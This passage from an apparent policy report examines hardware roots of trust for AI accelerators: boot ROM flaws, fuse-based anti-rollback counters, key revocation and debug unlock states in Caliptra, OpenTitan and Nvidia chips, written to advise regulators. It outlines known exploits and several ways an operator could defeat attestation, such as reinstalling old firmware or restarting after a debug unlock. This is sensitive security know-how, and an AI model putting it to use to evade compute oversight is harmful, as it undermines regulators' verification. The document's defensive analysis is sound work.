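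An immutable boot ROM is most valuable against insiders. If the maker could replace the first code the chip runs with a signed update, a bribed employee with access to the signing key, or a government giving secret orders, could install a version that reported whatever they liked. With a fixed ROM, the same insider can still sign malicious firmware, and the chip will run it. But the ROM hashes that firmware first, so a verifier can notice the unfamiliar hash unless the insider also controls the reference values.

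Software can't change the ROM, but it can be altered physically. According to OpenTitan, a ROM's regular layout makes it easy to correct in later production runs by changing the chip's metal layers, and also easy for a laboratory to tamper with. OpenTitan's hardware therefore checks the ROM's contents every time the chip starts.

### What a flaw in the boot ROM breaks

The damage from a boot ROM flaw depends mainly on whether the attacker can get the unique device secret. An attacker who takes control after the ROM has locked the secret may be able to run unsigned firmware without getting the secret.

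| Promise | Unsigned code runs, but the secret stays safe | The attacker gets the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checks | Fail on any chip where the attacker uses the flaw | The stolen secret doesn't affect them, but the flaw that exposed it usually does |
| Measurements | May be false, if the attacker takes control before the ROM records them | Anyone can invent them on another computer |
| Identity keys | Still prove that this chip is answering | Anyone with the secret can answer as this chip |
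| Revocation | The chip can ignore fuses that withdraw old signing keys | The maker has to revoke the chip's certificate, and perhaps those of every chip with the same flaw |

The revocation problem arises because the ROM itself enforces the key revocations recorded in the fuses. Under the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* boot ROM specification, the ROM reads a set of fuses to determine which of the maker's four elliptic-curve signing keys are still valid. Code that bypasses the signature check also bypasses this check.

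An inventory of genuine chips can remain reliable despite a flaw that only lets unsigned code run, but a claim about which firmware those chips run may not. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in Caliptra's ROM. An attacker who had already compromised the firmware of another processor on the chip could alter Caliptra's firmware after the ROM had checked it. The chip would then run the altered version while its attestation reports still gave the hash of the approved one. This is among the worst failures for a regulator, who could not detect the change from the report.

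### Documented flaws

Nvidia's most serious public case involved its Tegra processors for consoles and other small devices. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* reported that a boot ROM flaw compromised each processor's entire root of trust and let someone extract secrets from its fuses. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242* covers the same flaw, which affected the Tegra X1 in the original Nintendo Switch.

Apple's phones suffered less damage. An exploit called checkm8, released in 2019, let attackers run any code on them. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion of the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes vulnerability notices, explained that restarting the phone undid the exploit's changes to its software. Attackers also couldn't reach information protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. A flaw published in June 2026 affects newer iPhones too. According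 to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), it does not affect the Secure Enclave directly but gives attackers more ways to attack it. On an Nvidia GPU, the FSP is the security processor, so a flaw in its boot ROM could turn out more like the Tegra case.

Two vulnerabilities in server hardware threatened attestation. In 2020 the security company Positive Technologies reported that an Intel flaw, CVE-2019-0090, was in the boot ROM of the management engine, a small processor that starts before the main one. The company warned that an attacker could extract a key shared by a whole generation of chipsets. In 2021 researchers in Berlin used fault injection to take over the security processor in AMD's server chips and extracted secrets that let them forge attestation reports.

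Fault injection can also be a first step toward an easier attack. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk at the German hacker conference CCC, describes using it to copy the boot ROM out of a Tegra X2. The code contained a flaw that affects every X2 and is reachable over USB. Keeping ROM code secret therefore offers limited protection against an operator who can spare a few chips for experiments.

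| Made public | Products | Access needed | Remedy for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nvidia Tegra processors released before 2016, including the X1 | Physical, over USB | None |
| 2019 | Apple A5 to A11 (iPhone 4S to iPhone X) | Physical | Replace the device |
| 2020 | Intel chipsets older than the 10th generation | Physical, once Intel's updates are installed | Updates that close some routes to the flaw |
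| 2021 | AMD server processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Physical | None |
| 2025 | Nvidia Tegra X2, used in the Magic Leap One headset and Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 | Physical, over USB | None |
| 2026 | Seven Qualcomm chip series, used in phones, cars and industrial devices | Physical | None |
| 2026 | Apple A12 and A13 (iPhone XS to iPhone 11) | Physical | Replace the device |
| 2026 | Caliptra boot ROM 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 | Compromised firmware elsewhere on the chip | None; version 2.1.2 protects only chips built with it |

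Operators have physical access to their hardware, so they can exploit flaws that require it. *CVE-2018-6240* (2019), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another Tegra boot ROM flaw, this one requiring only control of the operating system, which operators also have.

Many of these attacks came through a USB connection that the chip uses for recovery or repair. Anyone assessing a GPU should therefore ask what external input its boot ROM accepts before checking a signature, including in modes that customers never use.

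Severity scores are a poor guide to how long a flaw will last. The Caliptra ROM flaw scored 5.6 out of 10, while Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) gives 7.2 to a flaw in Caliptra's replaceable firmware. An update removes the firmware flaw, but a chip built with the flawed ROM will always have the ROM flaw.

A maker may also know about a flaw long before its customers do. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported the Qualcomm flaw in March 2025 and presented it publicly at a conference in 2026. In the meantime, a regulator relying on those chips would have accepted the chips' reports. Regulators should therefore require makers to disclose boot ROM flaws to them confidentially as soon as the makers confirm the flaws.

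### No public flaw in a current data-center GPU

Nobody appears to have published a flaw in the boot ROM of a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, which is encouraging but weak evidence that none exists. The flaw in Apple's A12 became public nearly eight years after the first phones with the chip went on sale in 2018, even though phones attract many hobbyists who want to run their own software. Hopper dates only from 2022, and few outsiders can afford to damage an H100 out of curiosity.

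There also seems to be no public case yet of an AI model finding a boot ROM flaw. But a boot ROM's code stays the same while the tools for searching it for flaws improve, so a ROM that passed inspection in 2022 may fail a few years later.

### Preventing flaws and repairing them

The simplest precaution is to put very little in the ROM. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a design with two ROMs. A small base ROM, common to every chip that uses the design, checks signatures and can never change. The second ROM contains the start-up steps specific to each chip, where mistakes are more likely, and the maker can patch it. OpenTitan describes the base ROM as guaranteed to be free of bugs, which is better read as a goal. Caliptra's ROM does much more than this base ROM, including generating device secrets at the factory and handling requests to unlock debug access.

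OpenTitan's design stores patches in eFuses. Each patch carries the maker's signature and can redirect up to 32 places in the patchable ROM to corrected code. Makers would normally add patches at the factory and use field patching only as a rare backup. MITRE warns that fuses limit the size and number of patches, and that the code that checks a patch's signature can never be patched. Patching also weakens the protection that immutability provides, because an insider with the patch-signing key can change part of the first code the chip runs.

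The patch circuit also needs testing. One of MITRE's examples is a deliberately flawed chip from a hacking contest, where a wiring mistake left the patchable ROM unused. Nvidia could apply small ROM patches to its Tegra chips at the factory but not after sale, so it could protect later units of the X1 but not those already sold.

A board-level root of trust can stop a malicious file in flash from reaching a flawed boot ROM on the GPU. This helps against a remote attacker but much less against an operator, who can bypass the board-level check.

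Open code lets outsiders look for mistakes in the ROM before chips are manufactured and the mistakes become permanent. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, spent 30 person-days on Caliptra and found a high-risk flaw in the ROM that could have let a chip check one firmware image and run another. Caliptra's developers had fixed every reported flaw by October 13, 2023. The audit was clearly worth doing, but it didn't keep the same type of mistake out of later versions, since the flaw published in 2026 also let firmware change between the check and its use. The auditors also didn't have time to review all of the hundreds of places where the code switches off its programming language's memory protections.

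Kisliakov and colleagues also doubted the defenses against fault injection. Caliptra's software countermeasures covered only functions that a programmer had remembered to mark, and did not protect values as the chip read them from memory. The researchers considered voltage and current sensors in the silicon more effective, because an attacker who keeps the chip can keep trying until something works.

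Their audit covered only Caliptra, which is one part of a chip. They argued that when another processor loads Caliptra's firmware, that processor is really the root of the chip's measurements, so an assessor needs to know about every boot ROM on the chip. Sharing Caliptra's code also means that a flaw everyone missed could appear in several companies' products at once.

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of mistakes, but only those that its model covers. MacRumors reports that the discoverers of the 2026 iPhone flaw traced it to the USB controller hardware, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* adds that a configuration mistake in the ROM made it exploitable. A proof about the ROM's code that assumed the controller worked correctly could have succeeded and still missed the flaw. An assessor should ask which parts a proof covers, and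 whether "verified" means proof at all. For example, the expanded verification of Caliptra 2.2 that CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes relies on randomized tests and measures of how much of the design they exercise.

New silicon fixes the flaw completely, but only in chips not yet built. According to OffSeq's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability*, Qualcomm plans to do this in future designs. In Caliptra's case, few chips with the flawed ROM are likely to have been in use when the flaw became public in August 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an open-source vulnerability record, dates the affected releases to February and March of that year, and chips take a long time to get from finished design to data center. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists ROM version 2.1.2 as unaffected.

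### A flaw found after two years of sales

Suppose a maker sells 100,000 GPUs a quarter for four years, 1.6 million in total, and a researcher finds a boot ROM flaw after two years, when 800,000 are in use. Corrected silicon takes a year to reach customers, and a factory patch takes three months. Honest owners install field patches on 90% of the chips that need them, and 60% of boards have a board-level root of trust that blocks the malicious file. All these figures are invented for illustration.

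| Maker's response | Exposed after four years, if owners cooperate | Exposed after four years, if owners want the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps selling the same chip | 1.6 million (100%) | 1.6 million (100%) |
| New silicon | 1.2 million (75%) | 1.2 million (75%) |
| Factory patch | 900,000 (56%) | 900,000 (56%) |
| Factory and field patches | 90,000 (6%) | 900,000 (56%) |
| Board-level check only | 640,000 (40%) | 1.6 million (100%) |

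The table omits smaller ROMs, audits and formal proofs because they reduce the chance that a flaw exists, not the number of chips exposed when somebody finds one. If such work cut that chance from 20% to 5%, the expected number of exposed chips would fall by three quarters. In the 5% of cases where a flaw existed, the maker would still face the figures above.

Growing sales make the percentages look better. If sales doubled every year, new silicon would leave 47% of the chips exposed, and a factory patch would leave 27%. But an operator who wanted to cheat could buy all its chips second-hand from the early batches, leaving its whole fleet exposed.

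Field patches need the operator's cooperation. If the flaw allows false measurements, an unpatched chip may be able to report that it has the patch, so an inspector might have to watch the patching or test the chips afterwards.

A rule requiring recent firmware wouldn't exclude the exposed chips either. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, Caliptra's ROM has its own release number, and the security version numbers that mark important fixes apply only to the replaceable firmware. The regulator should therefore record each chip's ROM version at the factory, next to its public key. When a flaw becomes public, the regulator could stop relying on firmware claims from the affected chips and inspect them in person. If the flaw reveals device secrets, those chips' remote proof of identity also becomes unreliable. Chips with a corrected ROM can keep reporting as before.

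## Keeping old firmware from being reinstalled

When a maker fixes a flaw in its firmware, the old release keeps its valid signature. An operator who wants the flaw can reinstall the old release, and a chip that checks only signatures will run it. No update can repair a flaw in the boot ROM, but makers have a fairly good defense against operators reinstalling old firmware. Its main weakness is that it works only after the operator has installed the fix.

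### Counting fixes in fuses

The usual defense is a security version number, which the maker raises after fixing a serious flaw. It is separate from the ordinary release number, so several releases in a row can have the same security version. The chip's eFuses store the minimum security version allowed. At start-up, the boot ROM checks the firmware's signature and reads the security version from the signed part of the file. If that version is below the minimum, the ROM does not run the firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2025) requires Caliptra to reject such firmware even when its signature is valid.

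An eFuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so an eFuse counter can't use ordinary binary, where going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) requires clearing two bits. The chip instead counts burned bits, so an 8-bit counter stores 3 as 11100000 and 4 as 11110000. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* recommends three copies of each bit for some of Caliptra's counters. The chip treats a bit as burned if any copy reads as 1, because a fuse is much more likely to get stuck at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself. A power cut during burning can't lower the count, and the chip finishes burning the bits at the next start.

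### When to burn the fuse

If the chip raises its minimum firmware version too early and the new firmware doesn't work, the chip will refuse the old firmware that worked. If it waits too long, the operator can reinstall the old, flawed version in the meantime.

One solution is to give each release both its own security version number and the minimum version the device will accept. In an example from the CHIPS Alliance, a release has security version 10 but sets the minimum at 7. The operator can return to versions 7 to 9 while version 10 is being tested in use, and a later release raises the minimum to 10. This works well for a customer, but a regulator would want a deadline for the later release, because until then the operator can still reinstall a flawed version.

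Caliptra's own firmware has no separate minimum security version. In the newer mode, where Caliptra controls the whole start-up sequence, the chip raises the fuses to the firmware's security version once the boot ROM has authenticated the file. After a fixed version with a higher number first passes this check, the chip rejects the older ones. A maker that wants a trial period could release the fix under the old number first, then reissue it under a higher one.

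The chip has to check the firmware's signature before burning the fuses. Otherwise anyone could give it a file labeled version 128, and it would reject all its real firmware from then on. Caliptra also lets only ROM code burn these fuses, so an attacker who takes over the replaceable firmware can't raise the minimum. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* instead describes a counter that firmware can program, which probably makes it easier to use but exposes it to bugs in that firmware.

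### How long a counter lasts

Each increase uses up fuses permanently, so the counter eventually runs out. The table shows how long different counters would last if the maker raised the security version monthly or weekly.

| Counter | Increments | One a month | One a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's firmware counter | 128 | 10.7 years | 2.5 years |
| The smallest that Caliptra's specification allows | 64 | 5.3 years | 1.2 years |
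| Microchip's counter | 255 | 21.3 years | 4.9 years |
| One component's counter in a Caliptra example | 8 | 8 months | 8 weeks |

Makers are unlikely to need to raise the security version every month. Judging by the version numbers in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, the company released seven firmware packages for these servers between September 2024 and July 2026, or about one every 3.7 months. If every package raised it, 128 increments would last 39 years and 8 would last about two and a half years.

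Many packages don't change the GPU's start-up firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide* lists the same version for the H100 in releases 26.03.2 and 26.07.2. The first mutable code and the main firmware come with the driver, so they may change more often.

A chip with a full counter keeps working and still rejects firmware numbered below the counter's maximum, but it can no longer block a flawed release that has the maximum number. This is unlikely to matter if the counter is used only for security fixes, but it would be a serious problem for a regulator who also wanted to use it as a weekly clock for expiring licenses.

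The smallest counters protect individual pieces of firmware for the rest of the chip. Caliptra's newer mode has a second 128-bit counter for the signed list that covers all of these pieces, and chipmakers can add a 4-byte counter for each one. Each bit is stored three times, so 4 bytes allow at most 10 increments. The CHIPS Alliance uses 8 in its example. Several pieces can share a counter. If a piece has none, the chip skips its individual check and logs a warning, so an assessor should ask which pieces have their own counters.

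Caliptra also has a fuse that turns this protection off entirely, intended for products in which a separate root of trust on the board blocks old firmware. The CHIPS Alliance warns that makers must never burn the fuse on production chips, and recommends that ROM code enforce this by checking the chip's life-cycle state. Its manufacturing guidance treats the fuse as one to set at the factory, but it also allows burning it in the field. An operator who managed to burn it could reinstall any release whose signing key was still valid. Attestation would reveal the change, because the boot ROM includes the fuse's state in its measurements. A regulator should reject reports from any chip on which the fuse is burned.

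### Revoking a signing key

Security version numbers don't help if somebody steals the maker's signing key. The thief can sign malicious firmware and give it a version number the chip will accept. The maker then has to revoke the key by burning another fuse, after which the boot ROM rejects everything signed with that key.

Key revocation is less selective, because it blocks good releases along with bad ones. The maker has to re-sign its current firmware with a different key and get it to every customer before anyone burns the fuse. There are also fewer keys than version numbers, so a maker that revoked keys for routine flaws would soon run out.

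### Keys that depend on the version

Chips can also use the security version to protect secrets from old firmware. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's boot ROM does this with what it calls a key ladder. The ROM starts from a secret $R$ and applies a one-way function repeatedly, stopping sooner for newer firmware. If the highest possible version is $N$, firmware with version $v$ receives

$$K_v = \mathrm{KDF}^{\,N-v}(R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad K_{v-1} = \mathrm{KDF}(K_v).$$

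With $N = 128$, version 8's key, $K_8$, is the result of 120 steps, and version 7's key, $K_7$, is the result of 121. Version 8 can compute $K_7$ with one more step and read data that version 7 encrypted, but version 7 can't reverse the function to get $K_8$. An attacker who steals $K_7$ through a flaw in version 7 therefore can't use it to decrypt data encrypted under $K_8$.

The key ladder protects stored data, but a regulator cares more about the key that signs reports. Caliptra's boot ROM mixes the firmware's security version and the minimum version set in the fuses into the secret from which it derives the first firmware-bound key. It also records both numbers in that key's certificate. Old firmware can therefore still sign a new report, but the report can't pass as one from the current version.

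Caliptra can also replace its main firmware without a restart, so an operator might try to run an old version briefly and then switch back. The ROM records the lowest security version that has run since the last full restart. It also keeps a cumulative measurement of every version that has run, which later firmware can't erase. But a full restart resets both records. An operator could run an old version for a month, restart with the new one, and send a report that shows only the new version. A regulator needs more frequent reports to catch this.

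AMD's server processors use a similar method, deriving an attestation key called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key from a secret in the chip and the security versions of several pieces of firmware. AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and versions, so a verifier can tell from the key how old the firmware is. The method depends on the chip's secret staying confidential. The Berlin researchers who extracted those secrets in 2021 could compute valid keys for any firmware version, including ones the processor had never run. There seems to be no public documentation of versioned keys in AMD's Instinct accelerators, so an assessor should not assume that those accelerators have them.

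### What Nvidia documents

Nvidia publishes more about rollback protection on its networking parts than on its GPUs.

| Product | What its attestation report contains about old firmware | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Measurements that identify the running firmware | Whether there is a fuse counter, how big it is and when it increases |
| Board-level roots of trust in switch trays | Security versions of both stored copies of the firmware, and hashes of the version and revocation fuses | The size of the counters |
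| ConnectX-8 network adapter | Security versions and, in the newest format, the minimums | Reference values for the minimums |
| ConnectX-7 network adapter | One hash covering fuses and other hardware settings | A separate security version, and a reference value for the hash |

NVIDIA lists software rollback among the attacks that the H100 GPU's confidential computing mode addresses, but doesn't explain how that protection or the GPU's firmware revocation works. This matters because the main firmware comes with the driver, so an operator who wants an old version may only have to install an old driver. If the GPU does compare security versions, NVIDIA could easily explain how, and a regulator should insist on that explanation before relying on any claim about GPU firmware.

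Verification works much better for the switch trays because NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* includes reference values for their fuse hashes. A verifier can use these to check that a tray has raised the minimum firmware version it will accept, as well as installed the new firmware. An uncompromised tray can fail verification for a few minutes after an update, while it overwrites its second stored copy with the new firmware.

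On the ConnectX-8, a verifier can read the minimums directly, but NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* leaves them out of the published reference values, so a regulator would have to decide which minimum to require. On the ConnectX-7, NVIDIA reports fuses only as part of a combined hash, which is of little use without a reference value.

### Storage outside the chip

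Some products keep the minimum firmware version in flash memory or an EEPROM instead of fuses. An operator can copy that memory before an update and write the copy back later, which restores both the old firmware and the old minimum. Fuses inside the chip prevent this because replacing the other parts on the board doesn't change them.

A board-level root of trust with its own fuses offers intermediate protection. The operator can't reset its counter, but could replace the whole controller with a spare that never received the update. The spare has a different identity key, so a regulator who had registered the original would notice the replacement.

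If only the board-level root of trust compares firmware versions, an operator who bypasses it can load an old release, because the GPU's boot ROM will still accept the signature.

### Minimums raised by mistake and deliberate downgrades

The minimum can't be lowered, even if it was raised by mistake. Suppose an operator with 10,000 machines installs an update that raises the minimum, and the new firmware crashes on 2% of them. The operator can't return those 200 machines to the version that worked, and has to wait for the maker to ship a repaired release with a security version at least as high as the new minimum. Anyone who could raise the minimum without permission could cause the same damage deliberately, so the CHIPS Alliance requires chipmakers to control who can program the fuses in the field.

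Customers also have good reasons to go back to an old version, such as when an update slows their machines or breaks their software. The CHIPS Alliance calls this ability critical for the largest cloud companies. NVIDIA's guide for DGX servers includes a procedure for forcing a firmware downgrade. Rollback protection allows such downgrades as long as the old version still meets the minimum.

A regulator shouldn't ban downgrades outright. It could allow any version at or above the minimum and require the operator to report any downgrade. If the only version that works is below the minimum, the maker can add the security fix to the old code and sign the result with a new security version. This takes longer than reinstalling the old file but doesn't reintroduce the flaw.

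### Operators who never install the fix

All these protections begin with an update. The table shows what happens to one chip after its maker finds a flaw in firmware version 7 and fixes it in version 8.

| State of the chip | Can the operator run version 7? | What an honest verifier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | Yes | It is running version 7 |
| Updated to 8, minimum still 7 | Yes, by reinstalling it | Which version is running now |
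| Updated to 8, minimum raised to 8 | No | It is running version 8 and can't go back |
| Rollback protection turned off by its fuse | Yes | The protection is off |

A chip that has never received version 8 cannot detect that it exists, so the chip's minimum stays at 7 and it starts normally for as long as the hardware lasts. An operator that expects to exploit the flaw later can leave part of its fleet without updates, or buy second-hand chips that missed them, since a chip's minimum doesn't change when it is sold.

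The maker can't install most updates by itself. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, new GPU firmware on a DGX H100 takes effect only after someone power-cycles the system, and updating the board-level roots of trust requires cutting power completely. Old firmware can also stay in use for innocent reasons. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, two owners found that their GPUs had start-up firmware older than confidential computing mode requires. The GPUs worked, and one owner had to ask the vendor for the update.

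Attestation can show that a chip's firmware is out of date, but the regulator then has to act on the report. A rule might give operators 60 days to install a security fix and treat any later report from the old version as a violation. Operators can still block the reports, so the regulator also needs a rule for chips that don't report.

### What an expiry date would add

An expiry date would make old firmware a problem even for an operator that never installed anything. Caliptra already partly supports this. The signed part of each firmware file can contain start and end dates, which the chip copies into the certificates for its firmware-bound keys. A verifier that checks the dates will reject reports from expired firmware without needing an up-to-date list of bad versions.

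These dates have two weaknesses for a regulator. The CHIPS Alliance lets the owner supply dates that override the maker's, so an operator with the owner's signing key could postpone the expiry, and a verifier would have to look up the maker's date separately. The dates also apply only to the certificates. The boot ROM's documented checks don't compare them with the current time, so a chip with expired firmware keeps computing.

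To make the chip itself stop, the maker would have to add a check that blocks expired firmware and a source of time that the operator can't set back. Such a chip would force updates, but honest operators' working GPUs would shut down if the maker were late with a release, went out of business or came under political pressure. Nvidia's public opposition to kill switches suggests that it would resist building such a chip.

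Expiry would also depend on rollback protection. Older releases don't check for an expiry date, so an operator could avoid the check by reinstalling one of them. The maker would have to raise the minimum allowed version above the last release without an expiry date, which again works only on chips whose operators install the update. A regulator can't force this remotely on chips already sold, but the maker could include the expiry check and the higher minimum in new chips at the factory.

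## Closing debug ports, test modes and service unlocks

Signature checks and version counters control which firmware a chip starts. Makers also build in ways to stop a chip, inspect its internal state and change what it is doing, because they couldn't test or repair it otherwise. An operator who gains that access may not need to defeat a signature check.

### Why makers need a way in

An AI accelerator contains tens of billions of transistors, but a test machine can touch only the connections on the chip's surface. Designers therefore link the storage cells inside the chip into long "scan chains". The test machine shifts a pattern of 0s and 1s into a chain, runs the chip for one clock cycle, then shifts the result out and compares it with the right answer. Engineers also use a debug port, usually a JTAG port, to pause a processor and read or change its memory.

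Makers still need debug and test access after they sell the chip. When a customer returns a GPU that gives wrong answers, engineers have to find out whether one part wore out or a design mistake affects every GPU of that model.

The same access can undo the other protections. The chip holds the result of a signature check in a few storage cells, and someone who can write to those cells can change a fail to a pass. They could also let approved firmware start, wait for the chip to record the firmware's hash, and then change the firmware in memory. If they can read the right cells while the chip is using its device secret, they get the secret too.

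Google (2024) lists the motherboard's debug port among the places where a rogue insider could attack a server, since repair staff have a legitimate reason to open the machines. Google leaves the debug connectors off its motherboards, which is a sensible precaution for a company guarding against its technicians. But an operator who wants access can solder a connector back on, so a regulator needs the lock to be inside the chip.

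### Caliptra's life-cycle states

Caliptra stores a life-cycle state in fuses, and its hardware opens or closes ports according to that state. The table follows the CHIPS Alliance hardware specification. A token is a secret number that works like a password, and the controller is the circuit that manages the states.

| State | Open ports | Needed to enter | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
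| Raw | The controller's own port | Nothing; every chip starts here | Test |
| Test | Everything, including scan chains; only the controller's port while locked for transport | A token shared by every chip of the design, then tokens from the chip's fuses | Manufacturing, production, production end, repair, scrap |
| Manufacturing | The chip-level port; Caliptra's processors need another token | A token | Production, production end, repair, scrap |
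| Production | The controller's port, unless a signed unlock opens more | A token | Production end, repair, scrap |
| Production end | As in production | A token | Scrap |
| Return for repair | Everything, including scan chains | A signal on a physical pin and, except from the test state, a token | Scrap |
| Scrap | The controller's port, for reading the state | A signal on a physical pin | None |

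No step can be reversed. If the life-cycle fuses match none of the states, the chip is permanently unusable, so an operator who burns extra fuses to try to open a port may disable the chip instead.

The token that takes a chip out of the raw state is the weakest of these locks, because it is the same for every chip of a design. Someone who stole blank chips and knew the token could unlock them, then burn in their own tokens and firmware keys. The maker would have no reason to certify such chips, so they couldn't pass attestation, but they might still compute. The debug unlock in the manufacturing state also relies on a password instead of a signature. The CHIPS Alliance justifies this on the grounds that the chip is still in an authorized facility, which helps only if the regulator trusts that facility.

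The repair state needs the closest attention. Caliptra clears its secrets when a chip enters this state. OpenTitan, the source of Caliptra's life-cycle controller, goes further. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, hardware erases all the owner's stored data and code before a chip can enter the state. Both measures protect customers from snooping by repair technicians. For a regulator, though, a chip in this state is a problem because its processor still runs, all its ports are open and it can no longer prove its identity. Sending the chip for repair would also erase any usage log that a governance scheme kept in the owner's storage. A regulator should therefore insist that chips in this state stay with the maker until they are scrapped.

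A chipmaker can rule out the repair state by shipping chips in the production end state, but debugging may still be possible. The hardware specification allows signed unlocks in this state, whereas the CHIPS Alliance manufacturing guide lists no debug access there and in one place treats production end as the end of the chip's working life. An assessor should ask the chipmaker which version it built and see it tested.

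Scrapping a chip gives a regulator better evidence of its retirement than an operator's word that it has broken. Scrapping stops the chip from executing anything and destroys the secrets in its fuses, but an inspector can still read the scrap state through the controller's port.

### Eight levels of production unlock

A chip in the production state can open its ports temporarily without changing state. The engineer has to set a physical pin before the chip comes out of reset, so software alone can't start the process. Caliptra's hardware erases the working copies of its secrets before it opens any port. The engineer then requests one of up to eight levels of access, and the chip replies with its 32-byte identifier and a 48-byte random number. Whoever holds the keys for that level signs the reply twice, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with an ML-DSA key. The chip checks that the public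 keys match a hash in its fuses, verifies both signatures and grants the access.

The signed reply includes the identifier and random number, so each approval works only once, on one chip. But a maker will probably put the same eight key hashes into every chip of a product line, and anyone who stole one of the corresponding signing keys could then approve unlocks for all of them. Caliptra's reference fuse map has bits for revoking firmware-signing keys but none for revoking debug keys. Unless the chipmaker adds them to the design, a stolen debug key would keep working for the life of every chip already sold.

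The first level always gives access to Caliptra itself and the small processor that manages it. The chipmaker decides what the other seven open. On an AI accelerator, one level might expose temperature sensors and another the memory that holds a model's weights, so an assessor needs the chipmaker's list of what each level opens.

The effect on attestation is mostly what a regulator would want. An unlocked chip no longer has its device secret, so it should be unable to sign as the identity the maker certified. The CHIPS Alliance also specifies a debug flag in the certificate for the first firmware-bound key, so a verifier that reads the flag can reject the chip.

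After a full restart, however, the ports close, the chip reloads its secrets from the fuses, and its reports look normal again. No documented step in a production unlock burns a fuse. More frequent reporting would help, as it would with old firmware that an operator runs between reports. A better solution would be a small fuse counter that the boot ROM increments before opening a port and includes in every later report. Sixteen bits would probably be enough, since few chips need 16 investigations.

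### What Nvidia has made public

Nvidia doesn't seem to have published a list of life-cycle states for its Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, or described how its engineers unlock the chips. Most of the public information comes from attestation software and service manuals.

The GPU's attestation report includes the developer setting of confidential computing mode, but this setting doesn't imply that anyone has opened a hardware port. To check for an open port, a verifier needs NVIDIA's separate debug result, which is either "enabled" or "disabled" and doesn't identify the level of access or who approved it. The oldest format of NVIDIA's local verifier omits this result.

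The debug result can also be blank. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026) describes an H100 that had the mismatch in measurement record 9 that Google Cloud warns about, and whose debugging and secure boot fields were both empty. The user called this a known issue at Nvidia. This is one customer's account, and nothing in it suggests tampering. Still, a verifier should treat a blank field as a missing result rather than as "disabled".

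More is known about the parts around the GPU. NVIDIA's *mlxtokengenerator* describes debug tokens for network adapters and switches. A technician generates a token file for the device, a dedicated server signs it, and the technician applies the signed token. Some types of token respond to a challenge from the device, as in Caliptra. The software can prepare these for every suitable device it finds on a server, which saves technicians time but would also help a thief with signing access unlock many devices quickly. NVIDIA (2025) documents similar functions in the management controller of its NVLink switch trays, including generating and installing debug tokens.

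NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements* tells the operator to remove a debug token after a technician uses it on a compute tray, and to reset the storage of the management controllers and the processor. Both steps depend on the operator's cooperation, as a firmware update does.

Two other routes need no debug token. The operator can change a GPU's configuration settings, such as error correction, from the server. The diagnostics that customers run before returning a GPU can burn fuses to repair its HBM3 memory, so production GPUs must have some service route for writing fuses. Nvidia should be able to explain to an assessor which fuses that route can reach and what authorizes its use.

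### Failures in other products

In 2017, researchers at Positive Technologies used flaws in the firmware of Intel's management engine to run their own code on it and switch on its debug port. The flaws affected sixth- to eighth-generation Core processors and several Xeon and Atom lines. Intel released fixed firmware through computer makers, but the researchers warned that someone able to write to the flash memory could reinstall the old version. A different problem, reported in 2021, affected some Pentium, Celeron and Atom chips, where weak protection of a debug mode let a person holding the computer extract encryption keys. Computer makers fixed it with updates to the start-up firmware. In both cases, Intel had included the debug feature deliberately but had not protected it well enough.

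Service tools also leak. Many phones with Qualcomm chips have an emergency mode that accepts a repair program signed by the phone's maker. Aleph Security showed in 2018 that copies of these programs were circulating online, and that on some models they gave access to the phone's memory or broke its secure boot. Phone makers could close some routes into the emergency mode with updates, but a leaked program keeps its valid signature. Caliptra's approvals avoid this weakness because each works for only one chip and one random number.

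Pre-production parts are harder to recall. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported in 2019 that prototype iPhones with many protections switched off were on sale in a gray market, and that security researchers used them to study code they couldn't access on ordinary iPhones. Apple can't fix this with an update, since the owner of a prototype has no reason to install one. Apple later began lending specially configured phones to approved researchers, which reduced legitimate demand for prototypes. A prototype accelerator would pose an additional problem for a regulator, because it may compute as well as a finished one without appearing in a register of production chips. Makers should account for every test sample and either destroy or register it.

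### An assessor's checklist

| Question | Best answer | Caliptra | Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the unlock keys? | The maker, in secure hardware that needs two people to operate | Each chipmaker decides | Not public |
| Does an approval open one chip or a product line? | One chip, once | One chip, once, for production unlocks; ask about repair tokens | Not public |
| Can the maker revoke a stolen key? | Yes, on chips already sold | Not in the reference fuse map | Not public |
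| Do secrets disappear before ports open? | Yes | Yes | Not public |
| Does attestation reveal an open port? | Yes, with the level | Yes | On or off, but the field can be blank |
| Does an unlock leave a permanent mark? | Yes, in every later report | Only a move to the repair or scrap state does | Not public |
| Which repair centers can unlock chips? | A short list that the regulator can inspect | Each chipmaker decides | Not public |

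"Not public" doesn't mean the protection is missing. Nvidia may have good answers to all of these questions, and a regulator could ask for them in confidence.

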